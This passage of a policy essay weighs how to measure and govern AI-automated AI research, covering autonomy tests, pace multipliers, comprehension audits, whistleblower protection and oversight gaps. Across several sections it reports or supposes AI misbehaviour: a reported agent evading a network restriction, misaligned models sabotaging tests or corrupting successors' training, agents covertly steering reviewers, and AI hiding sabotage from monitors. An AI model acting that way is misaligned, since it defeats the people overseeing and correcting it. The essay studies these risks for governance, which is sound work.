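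The timing only partly supports this reply. METR dates the faster trend from October 2025, but in February 2026 Claude was still leading less than 1% of the research. A regulator who watched only that figure would have seen almost no sign of the acceleration in its first months.

The index looks like a better indicator of the part of the acceleration that AI caused. METR thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew over time, and the index rose in roughly the same way. But the February and August readings can't show whether autonomy rose before, after, or at the same time as the pace. Better models could also have raised both. In that case autonomy would still be a useful indicator, even if the acceleration came mostly from people with better assistants.

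The index would be less useful once a company had something to lose from a high reading. Suppose a regulator banned any laboratory whose AI led more than 30% of the research. A researcher who now gives Claude one high-level prompt for a week's work could divide the job into five smaller prompts and read the result of each before sending the next. Claude might then count as collaborating on the task instead of leading it. If the extra prompts took her an hour, the index could fall a long way while the research slowed only slightly.

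Clymer and colleagues suggest that companies use such measurements to strengthen their controls gradually, instead of waiting for a single threshold. They expect developers to see automation coming, and recommend tracking how much code agents write by themselves, whether agents can do work that takes people weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. In its May review, METR likewise asked Anthropic to report evidence that would give earlier warning of AI progress.

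Anthropic's policy allows for this, since the company writes that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. For example, a rise in the share of work that AI leads could trigger closer monitoring of agents and a new measurement of the pace of progress. If the measurement showed no acceleration, the company would have spent some staff time on a false alarm, but it could have continued its research in the meantime.

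## What human involvement still protects against

An autonomy test could be useful even if it gave no warning about the pace of AI progress, because people who take part in research may prevent other kinds of harm. This argument is strongest for loss of control, weaker for concentration of power and weakest for pace.

### Loss of control

A model may learn in training to pass tests by exploiting loopholes. If its company then uses it to filter the training text for the next model, it might tend to throw out examples that mark such tricks as wrong. The next model would pick up the habit more strongly, then filter the text for its own successor. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call this a "misalignment cycle" in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). A misaligned model, meaning one whose aims differ from its developers', could also corrupt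 the signals that reward its successor during training, or sabotage the tests that should expose the problem.

A researcher who reads a sample of the discarded text might notice the pattern. Suppose ten people look at different parts of the process and each has a 20% chance of spotting something wrong. If they judge independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one does. If all ten read the same AI-written summary, the chance may be little more than 20%. Automated monitors may share blind spots with the agents they check, so they can't fully replace these people.

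Tests of the finished model are not a reliable substitute either. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. A reviewer who looks only at test scores would also miss the difference, so people who follow how the model was made offer the most protection.

An outside attacker could also introduce the flaw. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn that research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took over one of these agents could subtly influence later systems.

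People can also stop a process that has gone wrong. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. That is a long time for an agent that works at machine speed, but it is still better than having nobody available to intervene.

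People still make the most important decisions, including those on research directions, large training runs and releases. Pistillo and colleagues expect risk to rise sharply if agents take over such decisions. A misaligned agent could then steer research towards designs that are hard to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste computing power. Setting an autonomy test's threshold at the point where agents take over these decisions would protect human control while it still exists, which is usually easier than restoring it later.

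*Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how a team with researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai shared decisions with AI while developing a language model. It draws on 769 task records from 56 participants. People made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and 93.4% of decisions about goals, although AI had often proposed the method. The team also asked about the most serious difficulty in each task. Human intervention got the work moving again in 76% of 588 cases, mostly because someone supplied missing context or worked out what was wrong. People took over the work in only 0.7% of cases.

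People can change the course of a project without doing much of the work. However, the records rely on participants' own accounts, and researchers may like to think they made the decisions. Each decision also came to cover more work. Over four weeks, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5.

Taking part in research also keeps people able to do it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. Learning a library is different from supervising research in a field one already knows, but a company whose staff stop running experiments may eventually have few people who could judge one, or continue the research if they had to switch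 the agents off. This is a good reason for the Beijing red line to require human assistance as well as approval.

### Concentration of power

Someone who wants to use AI to seize power needs a lab's staff to cooperate, or at least to keep quiet. Researchers can refuse to work on a project, leave, or tell outsiders about it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. The treaty would let governments interview researchers and offer whistleblowers asylum and money.

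Testimony matters because AI research is hard to see from outside. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. Researchers also benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so they often leave a paper trail. The paper is about enforcing restrictions on research, but the same witnesses and records could expose a company leader's secret project.

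The protection that team members provide by being able to expose a secret project weakens quickly as the team gets smaller. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of exposing the project in a given year, independently of the others. With 500 researchers, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 99%. If a labour uplift of 10 lets 50 people do the same work, the chance falls to about 40%. It probably falls further in practice, since a leader who needs only 50 of the 500 can choose the most loyal.

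Requiring human decisions sets a minimum team size. If those decisions make up 5% of the original work, uplift can't exceed a factor of 20, and a project that once needed 500 people still needs at least 25. But if people cut the time per decision from four hours to forty minutes, as in the ten-day project, the limit rises to 120 and about four people are enough. The chance of exposure is then about 4% a year, even though a person has approved every step.

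Chan and colleagues warn that if automation leaves radically fewer researchers, a handful of people with few checks on them could decide whether to develop and release dangerous capabilities. An autonomy test would not detect this problem if those people approved everything themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can shift power between people and institutions without acting independently, even when it behaves exactly as its operators intend. It cautions that concentrated power is not a catastrophe by itself. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

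Large teams don't guarantee protection either, because employees may not feel safe speaking up. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a 2024 open letter in which current and former employees of leading AI companies argued for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. The report notes that a company can take a clear risk and violate its own safety policy without breaking any law, so a statute that protects only reports of illegal conduct might not cover an employee who reports this. It is also unclear whether contractors would be protected. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that an industry-wide whistleblower programme could make many other AI rules more effective, as such programmes do in American financial regulation, but acknowledges that there are few empirical studies of whistleblowing.

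An autonomy test therefore helps with this danger only indirectly, by maintaining the number of people a project needs. Legal protection for whistleblowers addresses it more directly.

### Pace

Human involvement slows AI progress only if it takes time, and it does take some. Anthropic says Claude's working sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. This doesn't necessarily make research five times slower, because one person can run several sessions at once.

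The figure also shows why companies want to remove the delay. Removing half of the waiting would make a session 1.7 times as fast, and removing the other half would make it another 3 times as fast. Each further cut of the same size brings a bigger gain than the one before. *Atria Dawn* reports a similar case, in which many researchers ran their agents in modes that skip permission requests so that long runs would not stall. According to the paper, the limits on what agents could do came from convenience rather than deliberate choice.

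### Weston and Foerster's case for working together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that companies should build AI that does research with people instead of AI that replaces them as soon as possible. Under this approach, which they call "co-improvement", people and AI would choose problems, design and run experiments, and analyse errors together, and both would become better researchers. They expect co-improvement to reach superintelligence both faster and more safely than autonomous self-improvement.

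They argue that keeping people involved would speed up progress, because people and AI are good at different things and AI isn't yet mature enough to improve itself alone. They also think companies could train AI to be a much better research partner, as they have trained it to code. They cite past breakthroughs as evidence. AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition in 2012, needed ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures. Later advances in language models also combined new data with new methods, and researchers found each combination only after a lot of work and many dead ends.

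These examples show that human researchers can make breakthroughs and that better research tools would probably help them. But there was no autonomous research for comparison, so the examples don't show that collaboration beats it. Weston and Foerster's position paper reports no experiment.

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports, for now, Weston and Foerster's view that AI research goes faster when people and AI work together. METR found that AI sped up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. In the *Atria Dawn* project, agents recovered from the worst difficulties without help in only 23% of cases. But in April, Anthropic's agents did far better than two human researchers on one safety problem, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. Collaboration is probably faster for whole research projects, while agents alone may already be faster on narrow problems with a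 clear score. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, so collaboration's advantage may not last.

If they are right that research with human involvement is faster than autonomous research, their argument supports the objection to autonomy tests, because a regulator who banned only autonomous research would still allow the faster method.

If they are right about safety, their argument supports autonomy tests as protection against loss of control. They reason that people who take part at every step have more chances to steer the research, while an autonomous system might pursue a goal that its designers specified badly. They also hope that joint research will solve safety problems and perhaps even produce provably safe AI. The steering argument is plausible, and the researcher who reads the discarded training text shows how it could work. But the paper doesn't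 compare how many flaws get through with and without people.

The speed and safety claims can conflict in practice. A researcher who picks a better experiment speeds up the work and may make it safer. If she spends two days searching an agent's logs for signs of sabotage, she makes the work safer but slows it down. A company in a race would be tempted to keep the first kind of involvement and drop the second, and could still describe its research as collaborative.

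The proposal also doesn't remove the danger of a superintelligence that can improve itself. Weston and Foerster expect co-improvement to produce one if it succeeds. People would have had more influence over what kind of system it was, but they would still have to decide whether to let it keep improving itself without them.

In *Import AI 437*, Clark (2025) called co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. He asked whether its supporters were expressing their anxiety about automated research by hoping for "a world that is unlikely to exist", and answered "Perhaps".

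### Approval in name and approval with understanding

The safety argument depends on how well people understand what they approve. A person approves in name only if she has the authority to refuse but doesn't understand the work well enough to spot a serious fault. Approving with understanding requires being able to explain what an experiment does, why it is worth running and what would count as a bad result. Chan and colleagues similarly define oversight as understanding a process combined with informed control over it.

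Bodkin and colleagues consider approval without understanding "meaningless". They think a company needs real understanding to comply with the Beijing red line, and they propose comprehension audits to test for it. They argue that the volume of AI work may overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a small example. Its authors let groups of agents do research in fields they knew well, and the results arrived faster than they could review them. This was an inconvenience for them, but they warn that AI developers in the same position might no longer know when to stop.

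Reviewers may also defer to the AI. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, agents had covert instructions to favour a particular option, and people chose it 86% of the time. How worrying this is depends on how often people would have chosen it anyway. Still, a reviewer who sees only a recommendation and a summary is unlikely to notice that the agent has steered her.

In Anthropic's safety reviews of agent activity, people look at roughly 50 cases a week out of about 100,000 that automated monitors flag. Those 50 are at most one in a million of all transcripts. The figures understate how much people see because they leave out researchers who read the results of their own experiments. Nobody has published a test of how well the human reviewers catch faults that the monitors miss.

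Defenders of weak approval can reply that it at least leaves a record and a responsible person. If the loophole-seeking model's successor misbehaves, investigators can look up who approved the text filter and what she was told. She can warn the others, and a court or regulator can question her. Being responsible may also change how she makes the decision. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Mosier and others that found people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and relied less blindly on automation.

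This reply is somewhat persuasive, mostly when the reviewer has time to check the work. If a thousand experiments are waiting for her, she has reason to worry about being held accountable but can do little about it. The record of the work also doesn't depend on her approval. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems produce extensive logs, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's. Her approval adds a named person to the record and a point at which that person could have refused.

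Finding a flaw after it has entered a trained model may also be too late. The company may have to retrain the model, if anyone detects the flaw at all. Human approval in name only therefore gives some protection against loss of control, but far less than defenders of autonomy tests describe.

### Who accepts fast progress under human direction

Weston and Foerster come closest to saying that human direction makes fast progress acceptable. They want to accelerate research and see human participation as the way to steer it towards good results. They worry mainly about misuse and misaligned goals, and give little attention to how quickly governments could adapt.

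*Atria Dawn* accepts further progress only if investment in alignment and oversight grows with each advance. It warns that without real understanding, people could become reviewers who can only say "yes", and their involvement could become a "placebo". Bodkin and colleagues would stop work on a contribution if its authors could not explain it, but they don't object to speed itself.

Others think human direction is not enough. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the risk of losing control does not depend on full self-improvement and could begin to emerge now, while people are still in the loop. They quote Pachocki of OpenAI saying that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring "to a sufficient degree". Amodei called in September for companies to pace frontier development, even though people still direct research at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues leave open whether faster progress would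 be good overall, partly because institutions already take years to respond to a new technology.

Much of this disagreement is about which danger matters most. Someone who mainly fears misaligned successors has good reason to value a careful human reviewer. But that reviewer does much less to keep governments from running out of time, unless she also slows the research down. The table compares how well human involvement protects against each danger.

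| Danger | Full autonomy | Approval in name | Approval with understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Nobody checks whether a flawed model is shaping its successor | Someone can stop the work and answer for it, but probably misses serious flaws | People have a real chance of noticing a flaw in time, though they can still miss it |
| Concentration of power | A handful of people could control the whole project | A few loyal people can approve everything | The project needs more people who know enough to expose it, but they may share the leader's aims |
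| Pace | Human decisions cause no delay | Human decisions cause almost no delay | Progress slows if decisions take substantial time and the company doesn't add enough reviewers to make up for it |

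## Measures of pace and of human understanding

Other measurements are better suited to showing how fast a company's models are improving and whether the people who approve its experiments understand those experiments, neither of which an autonomy test measures. Some of these measurements arrive months late, and companies could distort most of them.

### The pace multiplier

The simplest way to measure pace is to put many models' test scores on one scale and see how quickly the best score rises. If it used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the pace multiplier is 2, provided AI contributed little to research in the earlier period.

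The choice of baseline can change this figure a lot. Suppose the index rose by 9 points a year for two years, by 15 points in the third year, and by 30 points a year after the speed-up. The new pace is twice that of the third year, 2.7 times the average of the first three years (11 points), and 3.3 times that of the first two. Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest rate the company sustained without much help from AI, which gives the lowest multiplier.

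The measured speed-up also depends on when the analyst dates the change. Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year for two years, then by 30 points in the third. An analyst who dates the change six months too early counts half a year of slow progress as fast, and gets a multiplier of 1.7 instead of 2. Dating it six months too late also gives 1.7, because half a year of fast progress raises the baseline. But an analyst who tries every date and keeps the one with the largest change tends to overstate it, since some periods look fast by chance.

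One unusually large model can also distort the figure. If it adds 15 points in a year when the gain would otherwise have been 15, the multiplier for that year is 2, even if the gain falls back to 15 the next year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes tests designed to deal with some of these problems. Epoch compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier models and checked how well the curve predicted later ones, mainly over the following six months. It repeated the analysis with estimated scores for the days between releases, so that a busier release schedule wouldn't look like faster progress.

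Epoch applied the tests to four measures. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of them: Epoch's capabilities index, METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete, and an index of mathematics tests. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of coding problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

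Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate because several other curves predicted almost as well. If progress follows a smooth curve, it has no break date, and the multiplier depends on which two periods the analyst compares. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training.

Epoch's result affects how to read METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, which includes the arrival of reasoning models. A baseline from before those models would probably have been slower and given a higher multiplier. Epoch's result also shows why a pace multiplier isn't enough to determine what caused a speedup. The earlier acceleration coincided with new training methods and letting models compute for longer before answering,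 and it might have happened with little help from AI in the research.

Anyone can calculate a multiplier for released models, but a change in pace takes time to show. Suppose scores typically scatter about 3 points around the trend. Two months after the pace doubles from 15 points a year to 30, the newest model is only 2.5 points above the old trend, which could easily be chance. The gap takes nearly five months to reach 6 points. Outsiders have to wait longer when a company uses its best models internally for months before releasing them.

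A company could make its progress look slower by leaving a strong unreleased model out of its index or arguing for a faster baseline, or make it look faster by training on questions that resemble the tests. Tests also stop measuring improvement once models reach the top scores. Chan and colleagues mention that this happened with Claude Opus 4.6 on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

Chan and colleagues suggest also measuring how much less computing power it takes each year to reach the same score. This comes closer to measuring software progress alone, but it doesn't measure the best achievable score, which could stay at 75% while the computing power needed to reach 50% falls every year. Using an old idea in a larger model can also look like new progress. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design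 at one training size and 26 times as efficient at thirty times that size. A company could therefore seem to have made its software four times as efficient just by building a larger model.

### How much of the change comes from AI

Suppose an index that used to rise by 15 points a year now rises by 30. If it would have risen by 18 without AI, AI supplied 12 of the 15 extra points, or 80%. That is METR's best guess for AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic. But ideas may have become so much harder to find that the index would have risen by only 10 without AI. In that case AI supplied 20 points, more than the whole acceleration. The index rises by 30 in both cases, so working out AI's share requires a comparison with research done without AI.

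A randomised trial like the one METR ran in 2025 makes that comparison most directly. If similar tasks take ten hours without AI and four with it, labour uplift on those tasks is 2.5. Estimating the pace of progress from that result still requires something like Cotra's calculation. Participants may leave out tasks they would hate to do by hand, which would make AI look less useful than it is. Randomly denying AI to whole teams for several months would come closer to measuring pace, but a company in a race is unlikely to agree to it. Any such trial also takes months, and the tools may be out of date by the end.

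Surveys take only days, but their results can depend on small differences in wording. A researcher who says that AI saves her 20 hours in a 40-hour week is doing 60 hours' worth of work in 40, an uplift of 1.5. If she says that her tasks take half as long, her uplift is 2. Someone could describe either gain as "50%". Chan and colleagues add that people may stop noticing help they are used to, and may not count tasks that AI has taken over completely.

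Surveys are probably more useful for comparing teams than for measuring the total gain. If everyone exaggerates by about the same factor, the ratio between two teams' answers is still informative. Suppose staff who make models more capable report an uplift of 6 and safety researchers report 2. Even if both figures are too high, safety work is probably falling behind. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track this difference, which a pace multiplier would not show.

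Records of how a company uses its computing power depend less on what people believe. A company already records what it spends on chips, so it could report every month how much computing power goes to training, experiments, customers and its own AI agents. If the agents' share grows much faster than customers' use, the company is probably automating more of its research.

Chan and colleagues also propose the capital share, which is the cost of computing power for research divided by all research spending. A company that spends $400 million on computing power and $100 million on researchers has a capital share of 80%. If it spends another $500 million on running agents, the share rises to 90%. But the share would rise just as much if the extra money paid for a bigger training run, so it should be read alongside the breakdown of computing use.

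Inc. Russia reports, citing a letter by the AI Security Institute, that the average OpenAI researcher directs almost six eight-hour workdays of agent work every day, up from about half a workday at the start of 2026. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, not counting shares.

That is a large change in how OpenAI does research, but it doesn't mean each researcher gets seven times as much done. Agents can spend hours on experiments nobody needed. Records of computing use measure what goes into research, so they can show that AI's role is growing before anyone knows how much it helps. A company could hide the growth by recording its agents' work as product testing, and an outside auditor would need access to the job logs to notice.

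### Forethought's warning and danger levels

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) suggested how to use these measurements before any of them existed for Anthropic. The note, which its author presents as rough, sets a danger threshold at AI that could make a company's software improve three times as fast as in 2020–23. If the computing power needed to train an equally good model halved every 12 months in that period, it would halve every four months at the threshold, falling to an eighth over a year instead of a half.

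Forethought sets the warning level at twice the old rate of software progress. The company would measure its progress every two months. If it found three years' worth of progress within 18 months, and AI was a plausible cause, it should pause development unless it already had much stronger protections. Trials and staff surveys would help to settle the cause, though Forethought expects it to be "pretty obvious to people in the lab". METR's experience suggests otherwise, since researchers there and at Anthropic were unsure how to combine the evidence.

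Forethought's danger threshold, a tripling of software progress, would also meet Anthropic's condition, a doubling of all progress, if software used to supply half of the overall pace, as in Cotra's calculation. A tripling doesn't require autonomy either. Forethought thinks it would probably require AI to do more than 75% of research tasks. In the growth equation with α = 0.5, it takes a labour uplift of 9, which people could reach while still doing up to 11% of the original work themselves, including every approval.

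The warning would be slow. If the pace of software progress suddenly doubled, it would take the full 18 months to accumulate three years' worth. If the pace tripled, the warning would come after nine months, all of which the company would have spent beyond the danger threshold. If AI is very likely to be the cause, Forethought allows a quicker version that requires only one year's progress in six months. This warning would come six months after a doubling or three months after a tripling.

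Cotra's estimates for Anthropic imply that software improved two to three times as fast as before. If that pace had held steady since October 2025, the 18-month warning would have come between July 2026 and April 2027. The quicker version of the warning could have come between January and April 2026, but METR thinks other causes mattered a lot in late 2025, so Anthropic might not have been confident enough to use it. These dates are rough because the gains probably built up gradually and Forethought uses an older baseline.

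Forethought knew that progress could accelerate too suddenly for the warning to come in time, so it added a test of autonomy. A company might choose ten research tasks and argue that an AI unable to do five of them alone couldn't speed up progress much. But if the tasks were complete research projects, an assistant like Paleka's, with no useful ideas of its own, would fail all ten and could still make a researcher ten times as productive. The test works better with small tasks, such as fixing code or running an experiment. Forethought requires that no AI could plausibly fail the test and still triple the pace of progress, but a company needs evidence from people working with AI to know whether its test meets that requirement.

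### People alone, AI alone and both together

Chan and colleagues propose an experiment that would provide such evidence. Three groups attempt the same research tasks: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI under agreed rules. Suppose that, of 20 tasks, people alone finish 4, AI alone finishes 6, and people with AI finish 14. The AI finishes only 30% of the tasks by itself, so it might stay under the limit set by an autonomy test, yet people finish 3.5 times as many tasks with it as without it.

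If AI alone later finishes 14 tasks and adding people doesn't raise that number, the company has less reason to keep people involved, even though they might still catch sabotage that the score doesn't measure. The experiment would therefore show when commercial pressure is likely to push people out, but not whether removing them is safe.

Recruiting enough experts is expensive, and a new group of participants may be better or worse than the last. The choice of tasks also affects the result, since vague problems favour teams and well-defined ones favour AI alone. A company could make its AI look less autonomous by choosing vague tasks. Independent researchers could run the experiment on released models, but they would need the company's help to test unreleased ones.

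Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how much attention people give to AI's work with software that records how researchers divide their time between tasks such as writing code, directing AI and checking its output. The totals need to be compared with the amount of work. If a researcher goes from reviewing ten experiments in four hours a week to reviewing 60 in 12 hours, her reviewing time triples, but each experiment gets 12 minutes instead of 24.

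A figure for time per experiment would be especially useful because the ceiling on labour uplift depends on how much time people's decisions take. The company could produce this figure weekly. But the software can't detect whether a person is concentrating or has left a log open on her screen while she does something else, and it doesn't record the thinking she does on a walk. Staff may reasonably object to being watched, so companies might report only averages for whole teams.

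Time spent on review doesn't show whether the review works. To test that, Chan and colleagues propose instructing an AI to sabotage experiments in a copy of the company's research systems, then counting how much of the sabotage the usual checks detect. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mainly tests automated monitors. A company could address this by running some trials with the monitors switched off, leaving only the human reviewers. Even then, an AI instructed to sabotage experiments may behave differently from one that hides its own aims.

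Real mistakes provide another check. The company would take a random sample of AI-written code and analyses and record who reviewed each one, what faults emerged and when. If serious faults turned up in 1% of the work that people read closely and 5% of the work they approved without comment, the difference would be good evidence of how many more serious faults hurried approval lets through, provided the two sets of work were similar. This evidence could come late, though, because a fault in a research result may go unnoticed for years.

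Other records take less effort to collect but are easier to misread. A company could publish a list of what its AI is allowed to do without permission, but a person might approve the remaining actions without looking. It could count the times its AI tried to subvert research, but a falling count might mean the AI had learned to hide its attempts. It could survey the people who sign off large training runs about how much they relied on AI, but they might be embarrassed to admit they simply accepted the AI's recommendation.

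Headcount matters for concentration of power because a project with fewer researchers has fewer potential witnesses. But Chan and colleagues point out that people may become more valuable just before full automation, since AI makes each of them more productive. The number of researchers could therefore keep rising until AI takes over the last tasks that need them. The share of automated work can mislead for a similar reason. By Amdahl's law, 95% automation limits labour uplift to a factor of 20, and the seemingly small rise to 100% removes that limit.

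### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test human understanding directly, in a meeting that resembles a thesis defence. Outside auditors spend about two weeks learning how the company works, then follow its research. They choose pieces of work, such as a new training method, a dataset or a completed experiment. They pick some at random and others because of warning signs, such as very little human comment on the code. They study the work without telling the people responsible, then call the meeting at short notice.

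In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the people responsible explain what the work does, why they did it that way, how it can fail and what the results mean. They may use AI to find a file but not to answer a question. If the auditors choose the filter for training text that a loophole-seeking model helped to build, they might ask which pages it discards, who checked a sample and what would have made the team reject it. The team doesn't understand the filter if everyone can repeat the AI's summary but nobody knows why certain examples are removed.

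At least one person must be able to answer each question about the design, the behaviour of the code and the way the team worked adequately. The team must also be familiar with the main findings and the analysis behind them. Nobody has to explain a trained model's behaviour beyond what experts in the field understand. There is no numerical pass mark. A critical gap on an important point is enough to fail a team, while a gap in a less important part can lead to a conditional pass with a deadline. A team that made a poor scientific choice can still pass if it understands what it did.

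After a failure, the company must pause internal and external releases of anything that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. The team can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its permission to release anything and be forced to withdraw earlier releases.

The number of audits needed depends on how common poor understanding is. If a fraction f of the work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

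1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10% of a company's work would fail an audit, 22 random audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the same chance takes 45 audits. The number of audits needed barely depends on how much work the company produces, so auditors can keep up even if reviewers can't. But audits will miss most of the failures. If 100 out of 1,000 pieces of work would fail, 22 audits would find about two. Random audits are therefore a good way to detect a general loss of understanding, but they are unlikely to find a single sabotaged experiment.

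The main evidence that understanding is declining is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues found that human comments per thousand lines of open-source code fell by more than half between early 2024 and mid-2026. Over the same period, the amount of code from the median regular contributor nearly tripled. Multiplying the two trends suggests that people comment about as much as before, or slightly more, but on nearly three times as much code. This calculation is rough, but it fits what He and colleagues found at one software company.

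The data don't clearly show that reviewers neglect AI-written code more than other code. The share that people reviewed was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written code, but the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight. A few very productive users of AI may account for the difference. A reviewer can also understand code without commenting on it, which is one reason to test understanding in a meeting instead of inferring it from records.

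A team could cheat by studying just before the meeting. The short notice makes this harder, and auditors are supposed to judge whether the team understood the work when it approved it, which may be the hardest part of the procedure. Someone who read an AI's explanation the night before can give much the same answers as someone who has understood the work for months, unless the auditors ask good follow-up questions or find records from the time of the approval.

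Auditors also have reasons to be lenient. They may depend on the company for income or access, and few people outside the leading laboratories know enough to question their staff. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer accredited auditors whom the company can't choose. They would also forbid managers to punish anyone over a failed audit, so that researchers aren't blamed for work they had no time to read. This rule may be hard to enforce when one team's failure delays everyone's release.

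Another objection is that AI may become better than people at checking AI's work, in which case requiring human understanding would slow the work without making it safer. Bodkin and colleagues reply that people should remain responsible until there is a strong case that automated checks are enough. That seems right as long as monitors can share blind spots with the agents they check, though better evidence could change this conclusion.

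Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. The proposed pilot would last three months and include at least 22 audits. It would require about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from company staff, not counting the time to give auditors access. That is a small amount of work for a large laboratory. But if the pilot found no problems, it wouldn't be clear whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. The pilot could resolve this by including a few teams that had deliberately not read their AI's work and checking whether the auditors noticed.

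Even a perfect audit wouldn't limit pace. A company could keep one well-informed person for each important part of its research, pass every audit and still triple its software progress.

### What governments can't see

Most of these figures exist only inside companies, if at all. Sarma and colleagues at RAND report that there is no systematic reporting on how much AI research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. The last figure would help most in estimating AI's share of the acceleration, but it is also the hardest to record, because a researcher may get an idea from an AI, change it and forget where it came from.

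The AI Security Institute raised similar concerns with the British government in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to Inc. Russia, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some, so governments can learn about new capabilities very late. Many available figures come from the developers' own assessments, and outsiders often can't check whether a company is keeping to its own safety limits. The institute plans to draft voluntary standards that cover the transparency of automated research.

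The institute's conclusions are tentative, partly for lack of such data. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute as saying it is "highly uncertain" whether AI will advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Burnham has asked AI companies to be transparent and wants independent experts to check how they manage the risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Voluntary standards would be a modest start, because companies with worrying figures have the most reason to withhold them.

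*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also recommends that the US government see more of companies' automated research. It argues that any policy should cost little if the feared risks never appear. Computing accounts and capital shares fit that condition well because companies already have most of the data.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies report sensitive figures in confidence, possibly as averages for the whole industry. Averages would protect trade secrets but could hide a sharp acceleration at one company. If one of five equally fast companies doubles its pace while the others stay the same, the average rises by only 20%. A regulator therefore needs each company's figures, even if the public sees only the average.

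### Which measures would have given a warning

METR dates Anthropic's faster progress from October 2025 but published its finding in November 2026. A warning from any of these measures before October 2026 would have given governments at least a few more weeks to respond, and possibly several months. The answers in the table assume that Anthropic had regularly collected each measure and shown it to a regulator, so several are guesses.

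| Measure | Main danger it helps to detect | Warning before October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Pace multiplier from a capability index | Pace | Probably by summer, with scores for unreleased models; public scores could have reflected a single jump |
| Forethought's warning level | Pace | Possibly by spring in the quicker version; the 18-month version might have come too late |
| Trials and staff surveys | Pace, and safety work falling behind | Surveys showed large gains by spring, but they were unreliable; a trial might have taken too long |
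| Computing accounts | Growing dependence on AI, which may lead to faster progress | Probably, though they wouldn't have shown how much AI helped |
| People alone, AI alone and both together | Pace, and pressure to remove people | Probably, if the company had repeated the experiment every few months |
| Review time per experiment | Loss of control through hurried approval | Possibly for weaker review, but not for pace |
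| Planted sabotage and records of faults | Loss of control | Possibly for weaker review, but not for pace |
| Number of researchers | Concentration of power | No, because Anthropic's workforce kept growing |
| Comprehension audits | Loss of control through approval without understanding | Possibly for declining understanding, but not for pace |

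## Limits that apply whoever does the research

If a regulator found that a laboratory's pace had doubled, it would still need a rule saying what the laboratory must stop doing. The rule could cap the laboratory's computing power, limit how far each model may surpass the last before safety work catches up, or forbid using AI to improve AI. All of these can apply to a laboratory where people approve every experiment.

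Some of the people who build the models want governments to prepare for such rules. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi counted 1,224 signatures (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they didn't call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Their request concerns "automated AI development", which may or may not include work by people who use AI tools.

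### Caps on computing power

A compute cap limits how much computing power a laboratory may use for a single training run or for all its experiments together. A laboratory that would exceed the cap must make the run smaller or stop.

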